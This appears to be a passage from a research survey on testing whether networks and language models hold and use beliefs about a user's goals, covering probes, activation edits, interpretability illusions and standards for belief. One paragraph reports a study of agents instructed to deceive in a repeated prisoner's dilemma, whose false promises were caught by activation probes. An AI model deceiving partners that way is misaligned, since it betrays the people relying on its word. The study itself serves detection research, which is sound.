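*Markovian Circuit Tracing* tests edits whose correct result is known in advance. Its small transformers predict symbols from a source with four hidden states. The benchmark sorts the activations into four clusters, matches each cluster to a hidden state, and replaces the activation at one position with the average of a chosen cluster. If the network treats that average as certainty about the state, its output should match the state's true symbol probabilities. The table gives the divergence from those probabilities, where lower is better,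 for sources whose symbols reveal the state well, moderately well or poorly.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | No edit | Correct state's average | Wrong state's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

The last row shows why an edit toward the wrong state makes a good control. Inserting the correct average nearly halves the divergence, but inserting the wrong average reduces it almost as much, so the reduction alone doesn't show that the edit succeeded. In the easy and medium cases, by contrast, the effect depends on which state the experimenter chose.

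A second test copies real activations from other sequences, so it avoids using averages that might never occur in the network. If the source and base belong to the same recovered state, the swap should barely change the output. In the easy case, swaps between different states changed the output by 0.236 and swaps within a state by 0.009. The gap shrank to 0.072 in the medium case and 0.002 in the hard one.

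In the easy and medium cases, the trained networks' outputs depended on the recovered state, even though probes had read the correct beliefs roughly as well from untrained networks. The tests cover one site and one position, and the clustering method was given the true number of states. The tests also jump from one state to another, so they don't show whether the network responds differently to beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8. A kitchen version could swap activations between histories that have the same posterior but a different order of moves, which should leave the helper's action probabilities unchanged.

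### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Even an edit that produces the predicted behaviour may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one activation on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. They found such departures with several common methods, including DAS. In the kitchen, an example would be a belief of 0.95 combined with a memory of only one move.

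Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate a pathway that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The output ignores the first unit, and the second is dormant because it is always zero. Now copy the value along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input $x'$. The units become

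$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right),$$

and the output is $(x'-x)+x = x'$. The edit seems to have found where the network stores its input, although neither unit it touched carries the input to the output. It took the difference between the runs from the first unit and used it to switch on the second.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to choose the correct one of two names. Swapping activations along a direction that DAS found in one layer's hidden units reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, although swapping all of those units slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output ignores, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. The same removal reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, and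 they consider that direction faithful to the model's computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that in the three-unit network the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can make the illusory direction take the place of the genuine one.

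In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how well false successes can be detected. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find out which edits had relied on them. In a pronoun task, when the planted pathways showed up as unusual activity in individual units, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes came mainly through them. Measuring the distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour did not help detect the false successes, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

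Liu and Chen got better results from a check further along the network. They limited later units to the ranges they normally take when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This identified false successes well, except when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task, but only for a form of DAS that could not use the genuine directions.

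The DAS training objective can also exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction moved the model's output on movie reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. DAS finds such parts when its objective rewards ever larger effects. Most of the excess disappears when the objective is to match the effect the network itself produces.

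For the kitchen helper, this means training DAS to match the helper's action probabilities at the source belief, rather than to maximize the probability that it serves A. Emneby and colleagues used a matching objective. If copying only the belief from a history where it is 0.93 makes the helper more likely to serve A than copying the whole memory does, the experimenter should treat the excess as a product of the method.

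### When the edit does nothing

A null result may mean that the policy doesn't use the belief. It may also mean that the edit was too small, was in a direction the policy doesn't use, or came after the policy had already used the belief. The original and edited beliefs may also lead to the same action, as 0.60 and 0.80 do in the kitchen.

The network may also hold another copy of the belief. If the helper keeps both a posterior and a count of moves, it can recompute the posterior at the next step and undo the edit. A transformer can attend to earlier positions that still hold the original evidence. An experimenter can test for this by repeating the edit at every later step or layer, or by editing all the copies at once.

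Compensation can hide the effect of erasure even without a full copy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one part of a language model, other parts made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes this repair as imperfect and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a simpler account. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Many later components already opposed those neurons in the intact model. Weakening the neurons weakened this opposition in proportion, so the verdict changed less than the neurons' own contribution would suggest.

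They discovered this by varying the strength of the edit. Straight lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a bend. Setting the helper's belief to a series of values can likewise reveal a weakened response that a single erasure would miss.

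Whole-state patching helps to interpret a null result. Suppose the experimenter copies the helper's whole memory from the history at 0.93 into the one at 0.63, with the same current observation, and the helper still asks. That means it also asks after the source history, so this pair can't be used to test whether it uses the belief. If copying the whole memory makes the helper serve A but the belief edit doesn't, something relevant is stored outside the edited directions. DAS can search for it, and the result can be checked on new pairs of histories. If no two-dimensional subspace reproduces the threshold near 0.9, the helper probably doesn't store a linear posterior there, although it may still use the log-odds, a curved code or a cruder summary of the moves.

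## Applying the tests to language models and assistants

The kitchen helper has three possible goals to track, and the experimenter knows the rule its partner follows. People who use a language model don't pick their goals from a list, and nobody knows the exact probability that a person with a given goal would type a given sentence. Users may also state their goal outright, in which case a probe that finds it in the activations may be detecting little more than the text of the prompt.

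### A reference for an open list of goals

*BayesBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how language models revise their beliefs over a conversation. Two of its tasks, social judgement and medical triage, have no exact posterior because their evidence is ordinary language, which has no known likelihood. For these tasks, the benchmark measures how predictions change from turn to turn and how accurate the final prediction is.

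A language model can supply approximate likelihoods. The support system in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) keeps a set of written hypotheses about what the user needs. For each hypothesis $u_i$, it instructs the model to act as a user with that need, and scores the reply $x$ that the real user gave:

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{k}\log p(x_k \mid \text{history}, u_i),$$

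where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. The system turns the scores into probabilities and drops the least likely hypothesis when the set grows too large.

Bayes' rule uses the sum of the log-probabilities, and the average gives much weaker evidence. Suppose each of 20 tokens is 5 per cent more probable under one of two equally likely hypotheses. The sum raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50 to 73 per cent, while the average raises it only to 51 per cent, unless the system rescales the scores afterwards. The likelihoods also come from the assistant's own model. If its activations matched this reference, the model would be consistent with itself, but its predictions about how people talk could still be wrong.

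A task with a closed list of possible goals is a safer place to start. The agent in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) considers six possible orderings of its opponent's priorities and updates a posterior over them as the dialogue proceeds, so an experimenter can score the belief at every turn. Larger goals can also have known answers. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) generated 500 planning problems in which a robot was given only some of a person's goals, and asked language models to work out the rest from the person's plan. In the satellite domain, Qwen3.5-27B named 55 per cent of the hidden goals but got the complete set right in only 15 per cent of problems. None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told them to. The study tested only behaviour, but problems like these would provide reliable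 labels for a probe.

### Test dialogues with measured evidence

Flight booking suits this kind of test. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) introduced a game in which a user and an assistant see three flights in each round, and the assistant has to learn the user's preferences well enough to choose flights in later rounds. Some of the user's messages reveal a preference ("the flight with the most stops"). Others only identify a flight ("american is the flight that i want"), so the assistant has to infer why the user wants it. In a prompt from *Value of Information* (2026), the user says that their preferences are fixed, identifies the preferred flight from each past round only by number, and asks for a recommendation in a new round.

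In a made-up version with an easy-to-calculate posterior, the user cares about price, speed or comfort, each equally likely. Every round offers three flights, one the cheapest, one the fastest and one the most comfortable. The user picks the best flight for their priority 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent of the time. In the final round, the assistant can also recommend a compromise that is nearly the cheapest and nearly the fastest. The best flight for the user's priority is worth 1, the compromise is worth 0.9 to a user who cares about price or speed, and anything else is worth 0.

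| User's past choices | Posterior (price, speed, comfort) | Best recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | Compromise |
| Cheapest, cheapest | 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 | Cheapest |
| Cheapest, fastest | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | Compromise |
| Cheapest, cheapest, fastest | 0.79, 0.17, 0.04 | Compromise |

Price is the most likely priority in three of the rows, but the cheapest flight is the best option in only one of them. Without the compromise, a model could do equally well by storing only its best guess. The experimenter can also control how much each choice reveals. If users picked their favoured flight 40 per cent of the time and each other flight 30 per cent, seeing a user pick the cheapest flight once would raise the probability of price from 0.33 only to 0.40.

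Pretraining doesn't give a model these percentages. The experimenter can state them in the prompt, which turns the task into a probability exercise, or show the model enough completed dialogues to learn them. If neither is possible, it makes sense to compute several references with different percentages, as with the kitchen partner's $\beta$.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares three related language models with an exact Bayesian assistant on a flight task. It distinguishes the recommended option, the probabilities given to the three flights, and the beliefs about the user's preferences. Agreement on recommendations alone would be little evidence that a model's beliefs match the ideal assistant's, because very different beliefs lead to the same recommendation in the first and third rows of the table.

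The tests should also control for wording. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as understanding intent if its responses have the same distribution for every phrasing of one intent and different distributions for different intents. An experimenter can apply this criterion to activations too. Along the directions that carry the candidate belief, paraphrases should produce the same activations, and different user priorities should produce different ones. Because the user's preferences are fixed, reordering the rounds of a dialogue should not change the belief either.

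### Text-only baselines

For a language model, the control probe on the policy's observations becomes a text-only baseline, which predicts the user's goal from the words in the conversation. The simplest version is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order.

The flight dialogues can defeat this baseline the same way swapping the ingredients did in the kitchen. The user's messages contain only flight numbers, and the experimenter shuffles which flight gets which number. Two dialogues can then contain exactly the same words while one user keeps choosing the cheapest flight and the other the fastest, so word counts can't separate them. A stronger baseline, such as a separate small network trained on the full text, would test how hard it is to connect the numbers to the flights.

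Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, compared several baselines of this kind. Their agents, all running on Gemma-3-12B, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and exchanged messages. The researchers tried to predict whether agents that had been instructed to deceive, and had promised to cooperate, intended to do so. A classifier on the message text had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given the main facts in the prompt scored 0.76, one given the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50, and a probe on the activations scored 1.00.

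The gap is large, but only 25 of the 1,261 promises came with a real intention to cooperate. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also recorded the activations as the agent declared its action, when the network must already encode its output. The result concerns the agent's own intention. A probe for a partner's goal should be fitted to activations recorded earlier, before the model has chosen an answer.

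When a model reasons in writing, the baseline should receive that reasoning too. If the model has written that the user seems to care about price, its later activations will reflect that sentence, and any competent text classifier can find the same information in it.

### Attributes and factual beliefs

Much of the research on how language models represent people concerns fixed attributes. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) decoded the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chat model. They generated thousands of conversations by having language models play users with each attribute. They added an unfinished sentence about the attribute, such as "I think the age of this user is", and fitted linear probes to the activations at its last token. On held-out conversations,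 the probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. The dashboard showed the probes' estimates to users, who could correct them.

Chen and colleagues fitted a second set of probes at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence. These were slightly less accurate (91 to 96 per cent) but better for steering. Edits with them changed the answers as intended on 93 to 100 per cent of the test questions, compared with 80 to 93 per cent for the first set. In one example, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, then said that no direct flights existed after the researchers set the user's status to low. Emneby and colleagues later found a much larger difference between accurate probes and those effective for steering. Chen and colleagues' dashboard also showed a confidence percentage for each attribute, but this was the probe's confidence and not necessarily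 the chatbot's.

A user attribute such as income can be evidence about the user's goal without being a goal itself. A user with little money may still want the fastest flight because a relative is ill. An assistant could adjust its answers to income without representing what this particular user is trying to achieve.

Other research examines what a model represents about another person's factual beliefs. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which, for example, one character fills a bottle with beer and another then fills a cup with coffee. The model had to say what a character believed a container held, answering "unknown" if the character hadn't seen it filled. The researchers analysed 80 examples that the model answered correctly.

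In the proposed mechanism, called a lookback, the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story, and stores the markers for the character and object alongside the drink. When the model is asked a question, copies of the relevant markers at the end of the prompt let it find the matching drink. This gives it a pointer, such as "the second drink", and it uses another lookback to retrieve the word itself.

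Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions to distinguish layers that hold a pointer to the answer's position from layers that hold the answer word itself. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In a second story with different drinks, the correct answer is tea, the first drink. They copied the activations at the final token from the second story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the copied activations contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. Beer was not the correct answer in either story, so this is strong evidence that these layers held a pointer to a position.

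Another experiment used a sentence stating whether one character could see the other. At layers 10 to 23, changing the activations at that sentence affected the answer, and after layer 31, changing those at the question and answer did. Between these ranges, neither change was enough by itself. Making both changes together worked throughout, because the model could again match the marker in the question with the one in the sentence.

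This research concerns what characters think is in a container, so it doesn't show that the model tracks what anyone wants. It does suggest that a test for goals could go wrong by probing too early. A language model might keep evidence about the user at several points in the conversation and combine it only when it has to decide, and a probe on earlier tokens would then find no running posterior.

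### Decoding what a user wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested directly whether a model represents a sender's goal. The messages came from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse, who wanted either recognition or criticism. The two kinds of message ended with identical words, and only an earlier sentence revealed which the sender wanted. Kwon used eight phrasings of each intent and always tested the probe on phrasings it had not been fitted on.

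A bag-of-words classifier scored 48 per cent on the new phrasings, which is about chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right 74 per cent of the time at layer 6 and every time at layer 24. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the answer, accuracy was perfect at every layer. Probes also reached 100 per cent in five other models.

In these messages the sender more or less states the goal. Kwon therefore tried messages that only imply it, for example by saying the object was a birthday present or part of a portfolio. Probes identified the intent 87 to 95 per cent of the time in six models, compared with 65 per cent for a bag-of-words baseline. Mentioning a birthday present also makes a message sound warmer, so Kwon fitted probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy fell to 83 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and 63 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the information the probes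 use therefore seems to depend on the kind of context, especially in Llama-3.1-8B.

The models did not always act on the intent. When people sought recognition, Qwen2.5-3B withheld unwanted feedback only 65 per cent of the time. The probe did best at layer 24, but adding the average difference between the two groups' activations at that layer didn't help. Adding the probe's weight vector at layer 30 raised the figure to 98 per cent. In a separate comparison, none of 48 random vectors of the same size had as large an effect.

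It isn't clear that this edit changes a belief about the user. The edit also reduced feedback to people who had asked for it, from 77 to 7 per cent of replies in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 per cent in the other. A model that believed the user wanted recognition might behave this way, but so might one with a general tendency to withhold criticism. Kwon argues against the second explanation because the steering direction was almost at right angles to the direction that best predicted whether a reply contained feedback, though the estimate of that predictive direction was noisy. In a further test of whether people wanted support or practical help, probes were right 71 to 86 per cent of the time, but steering worked no better than random edits.

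Kwon's experiments provide good evidence that language models represent information about a sender's goal and some evidence that the models can use it. The experiments don't test whether the models represent a posterior, because each message has one of two labels and no computed probability. A next step would be to mix cues of known strength and check whether the activations reproduce the resulting intermediate probabilities.

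In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, in several layouts, and average the model's own answer probabilities. The 13 questions cover attributes, such as education, and coarse intentions, such as whether the user wants the truth or wants to confirm an existing view. They then use one map to compress the model's activations after the conversation into 128 numbers, and a second to add these numbers to the activations of a copy that sees only a question. They adjust both maps until the copy's answers match the original's.

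Edits to the 128 numbers changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user as intended in 78 per cent of cases, against 21 per cent for ordinary steering and 13 per cent for random edits. The comparison favours the new method because its training rewarded producing such answers. Its edits also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes. Changing the inferred intent affected how often the model refused requests, so this information influences more than the model's answers about the user.

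Holmov and colleagues' results on test data matter for anyone designing artificial dialogues. In Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted probes on conversations that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.99 (macro-F1, an average over categories) on similar conversations but only 0.43 on natural ones. Probes fitted on the model's own inferences from natural conversations scored 0.70. The labels for the natural conversations were the model's answers, so the scores there measure agreement with those answers. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may depend on how the question is asked. The distribution they elicited from the model would be a useful second reference beside a Bayesian posterior, because a model can hold a consistent belief that is wrong.

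### Curved beliefs and the search for simplexes

If a language model holds graded beliefs, it may not store them in a flat triangle. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model had to infer the curve's mean and spread (standard deviation) from the list alone. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution.

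The researchers then recorded activations for means from 300 to 700 with a fixed spread of 100, and for spreads from 20 to 200 with a fixed mean of 500. Each set of activations lay along a smooth curve. A set of linear probes distinguished the means with 87 per cent accuracy in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last. But a probe fitted to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate for pairs further along the curve, because the direction of increasing mean changes along it.

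The usual steering method subtracts the average activation for a mean of 300 from the average for a mean of 700 and adds part of the difference to the model's activations. When Sarfati and colleagues used it to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500, the predicted spread also grew far beyond 100. The spread stayed close to 100 when they moved the activations along the curve instead.

A graded belief could account for some of that widening. If a network stored probabilities linearly, the point halfway between certainty about 300 and certainty about 700 would represent even odds between them. The predicted numbers would average 500 with a spread of about 224, and they would form two peaks. In the kitchen, the point halfway between certainty about dish A and certainty about dish C would likewise represent doubt between those two dishes, not a belief about dish B. An experimenter should therefore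 decide whether an edit is meant to change the best guess or the confidence, and measure both.

The spread of the numbers also differs from the model's uncertainty about their mean. After seeing 100 numbers with a spread of 100, an ideal observer knows the mean to within about 10. The curves therefore mostly cover confident estimates of the mean and don't show how the model would represent serious doubt between two means.

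The experiments also show how much a reference depends on its assumptions. After 1,000 numbers, the mean switched from 300 to 700. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to 700, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. An observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would average all the numbers and, after 300 new ones, still expect a mean of about 392, so the model isn't Bayesian by that standard. But an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly, and the model responded faster with each further switch, as if it had learned to expect them.

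Levinson (2026) looked for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B without choosing the hidden states in advance, in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which had 16,384 features in this case. Levinson grouped features that wrote to similar parts of the residual stream, fitted a simplex to each group's activity, and kept the 13 groups that fitted best. Levinson also put random groups of features through the same procedure for comparison, and three passed the initial screening.

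A group of features can look like a simplex even when each feature covers its own type of text and nothing represents a mixture. The main test therefore checked whether a position inside the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 real groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the random groups did. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a position combines several features, and Levinson notes that this might explain one of the strongest results.

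In the steering test, another language model judged whether text generated after an edit matched the description of the intended corner. The highest score, 0.419, came from a group that had also passed the predictive test. The other seven qualifying real groups scored 0.118 to 0.356 and the random groups scored 0.150 to 0.358, so steering alone did not distinguish real groups from random ones.

The best group seems to concern grammatical person, with corners for text about others, text about oneself and text addressed to "you". The judge could hardly recognise text addressed to "you", even when it was unedited. The group passed the predictive test only near its corners. In the interior, where a graded belief would matter most, its best single feature did better than the group as a whole. Natural text has no known hidden state to check the positions against, so the search produces candidates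 for further testing. Dialogues with a computed posterior could provide that check and show whether any group responds to a user's goal.

### The belief-action gap and written reasoning

A language model may hold the right information and still choose badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, proposed a way to measure this. Let $q$ be a decoded belief over states $s$, and let $V(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$. The expected regret of the chosen action splits into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

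$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{q}[V(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[V(s,a)],$$

$$I=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\max_{a'}V(s,a')\big]-\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{q}[V(s,a')].$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap, the value lost by not taking the best action for the current belief. $I$ is the value of perfect information, the amount the agent could gain by learning the true state before acting. Suppose the kitchen helper's belief is (0.60, 0.40, 0) and it serves dish A. The expected payoff is 0.2 for serving A, 0.8 for asking, and 1 for a helper that knows the right dish. The gap is therefore 0.6 and the value of perfect information is 0.2. If the helper asks instead, the gap is zero, but the value of perfect information is still 0.2.

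Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 decisions by the language model gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Probes estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. The researchers inferred the values from the model's own choices. They also compared the actions it chose when forced to act before any reasoning with those it chose after written reasoning.

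| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the actions matched the decoded beliefs more closely, although those beliefs had become less certain. The gap also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 for states that were not used to fit the probes.

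There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, the model could see the whole grid, so it had little reason to be uncertain about where it was. The probes identified its exact position in new states 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after it, so the rise in uncertainty may only mean that the position became harder to decode. Second, the researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. The fitted values predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's actions before reasoning, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance with four actions, and 45.2 per cent afterwards. Part of the change in the gap may therefore come from the value estimates.

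The beliefs in this experiment concerned the state of the grid. There was no partner, and the prompt specified where the model should go. The same calculation could apply to a user's goal if $s$ stood for what the user wants and the experimenter set the payoffs, as in the flight example. Setting the payoffs would also remove the need to infer values from the model's choices.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's actions by editing its activations. Near the end of the reasoning, a probe could predict from the activations how settled the model's choice was. But adding a direction associated with another action produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the full activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's action in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

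Changes to the written reasoning had far more influence. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if its first choice had a probability below 0.7. It still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6 per cent of the time.

The difference makes sense if the written reasoning serves as the model's memory. Once the model has written "the user probably cares about price", every later token can draw on that sentence. Editing the activations at a few positions leaves the text unchanged, so the model can recover the original belief from it. To test this, an experimenter would have to edit the text and the activations separately and together, and repeat the activation edits with written reasoning turned off.

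The added sentence named an action, so the model may only have followed a suggestion. A test of belief should change the description of the user in the reasoning without naming a recommendation. In the flight example, after the user has twice chosen the cheapest flight, the experimenter could replace "almost certainly cares about price" with "could care about price or speed". A model that uses its written belief correctly should then recommend the compromise instead of the cheapest flight.

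## Whether a used belief amounts to uncertainty about the policy's own objective

Suppose the kitchen helper passes every test so far. A probe recovers the reference posterior from its memory, and edits to that posterior change its choices at the predicted threshold. The helper then has an internal state that tracks its partner's goal and guides its actions, but it isn't yet clear that this state is a belief. Even if it is, the helper may treat the partner's goal as one more useful fact and have no uncertainty about its own objective.

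### Standards for calling an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what we decode should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the beliefs should fit together logically and survive rewording.
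- Uniformity: one decoding method should work across subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind beliefs about whether sentences are true, but their requirements also apply to a goal posterior. For beliefs that come in degrees, they measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to forecasters who report the probabilities they actually hold. The log loss of a goal probe is one such rule.

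Probe outputs are weak evidence that a network's beliefs are coherent. A softmax probe's outputs add up to one whatever the network represents. Separate probes for "A", "B" and "A or B" would also agree with one another if each fitted well, because each would estimate frequencies among the same episodes. The helper's choices provide a better test. Suppose an edit sets the belief to (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and the helper can serve a tray holding both A and B, which satisfies a partner who wants either. Neither dish alone passes the 0.9 threshold, but the tray would satisfy the partner with probability 0.95, so a coherent helper should serve it.

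Coherence does sometimes fail. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-tested other researchers' probes for detecting whether a language model believed a statement. The probes were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but between 40 and 60 per cent accurate once the set included negated sentences, even when they had been trained on some negations.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity partly on practical grounds. A helper could store its posterior differently in every kitchen and still track its partner's goal, but a probe fitted in one kitchen would then be useless in the next. They leave open whether beliefs must also change coherently over time. We can require this of a goal posterior, because Bayes' rule specifies how each belief should follow from the last.

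Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, has a shorter list: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To test use, the experimenter makes the activations less informative about the property and checks whether the output gets worse. To test misrepresentation, the experimenter edits the activations to represent the property more accurately and checks whether the output improves. Both edits should work according to every plausible probe, since no single probe is sure to read the activations as the later layers do, and both should leave other properties roughly unchanged.

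In the last test, the "truth" toward which a goal posterior is corrected should be the reference posterior, not the partner's actual goal. A partner who wants dish B goes left four times in a row one time in sixteen, and a helper that then gives A a probability of 0.91 has made no mistake, even though moving its belief toward B would improve the outcome. Suppose instead that a helper considers only the last four moves, and its partner has gone left seven times and right once, with the right among those four. The helper gives A a probability of 0.56 and asks, for a payoff of 0.80. All eight moves together give A a probability of 0.93, so a corrected helper should serve A, for an expected payoff of 0.85.

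Not everyone thinks misrepresentation belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not mention misrepresentation, because representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the requirement redundant, because any state that can mark a claim as true can also mark a false one as true. The correction test is still worth running, because it predicts which of the helper's failures will disappear.

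Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty is a property of an observer's belief, not of the world, so experimenters have to estimate it from the input or from behaviour. They ask whether neural activity changes with uncertainty, still does so when a confounding feature is held fixed, ignores irrelevant features, and influences behaviour. In the kitchen, time is again the obvious confounder, because confidence usually grows with the number of moves.

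The strictest test that Walker and colleagues describe keeps the input constant and checks whether the uncertainty decoded from the brain still predicts what the subject does. This is possible because noise in the brain makes the same picture produce different activity on different trials. A trained network normally produces identical activations from the same history, so the experimenter has to create the variation by editing them.

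### The worry that anything can be described as Bayesian

A more basic objection is that the description may be too easy to satisfy. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that if an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of acceptable states, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. The beliefs in their theorem only sort states into possible and impossible, without probabilities.

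The construction is simple. Take a set $R$ of pairs $(x, y)$ of agent states and environment states, chosen so that a system starting in $R$ stays in $R$, and so that every pair in $R$ is acceptable. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer says that it believes the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

Even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a belief, but it has only one internal state, so that belief is always the same set. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change as clues came in. They call the doorstop's interpretation trivial but don't offer a way to measure triviality.

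McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for behaviour. Any deterministic policy is the single best policy for some imagined combination of environment and goal, because one can always imagine an environment in which any departure from what the policy does makes success impossible. According to *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), one machine may also have several consistent interpretations that differ in substance, and one can't choose between them from its internal dynamics alone.

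The same choice can also fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent wants to succeed at least once. On the first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which has happened. It then needs action A to succeed in X and action B to succeed in Y. The best choice is B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who assumed that the agent wanted to succeed as often as possible would conclude from this choice that it believed it was in Y, even though the probability of Y is only 0.1.

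These results are a problem mainly for an observer who chooses the interpretation after seeing the system. In the tests described so far, the experimenter first fixes the list of goals, the prior and the partner model, then predicts a particular posterior for every history. Very few systems would match those posteriors by accident. Interventions add another constraint, because an interpretation made up to fit the recorded activations gives no reason to expect the right action after the experimenter edits them. Virgo and colleagues regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system, even though the observer chooses whether to use that interpretation.

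A further check is to test on new combinations of familiar conditions. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* contrasts a person who represents probabilities with one who has learned something like a look-up table of the trained conditions. Both do well on the trained conditions, but only the first can respond correctly to a new combination immediately.

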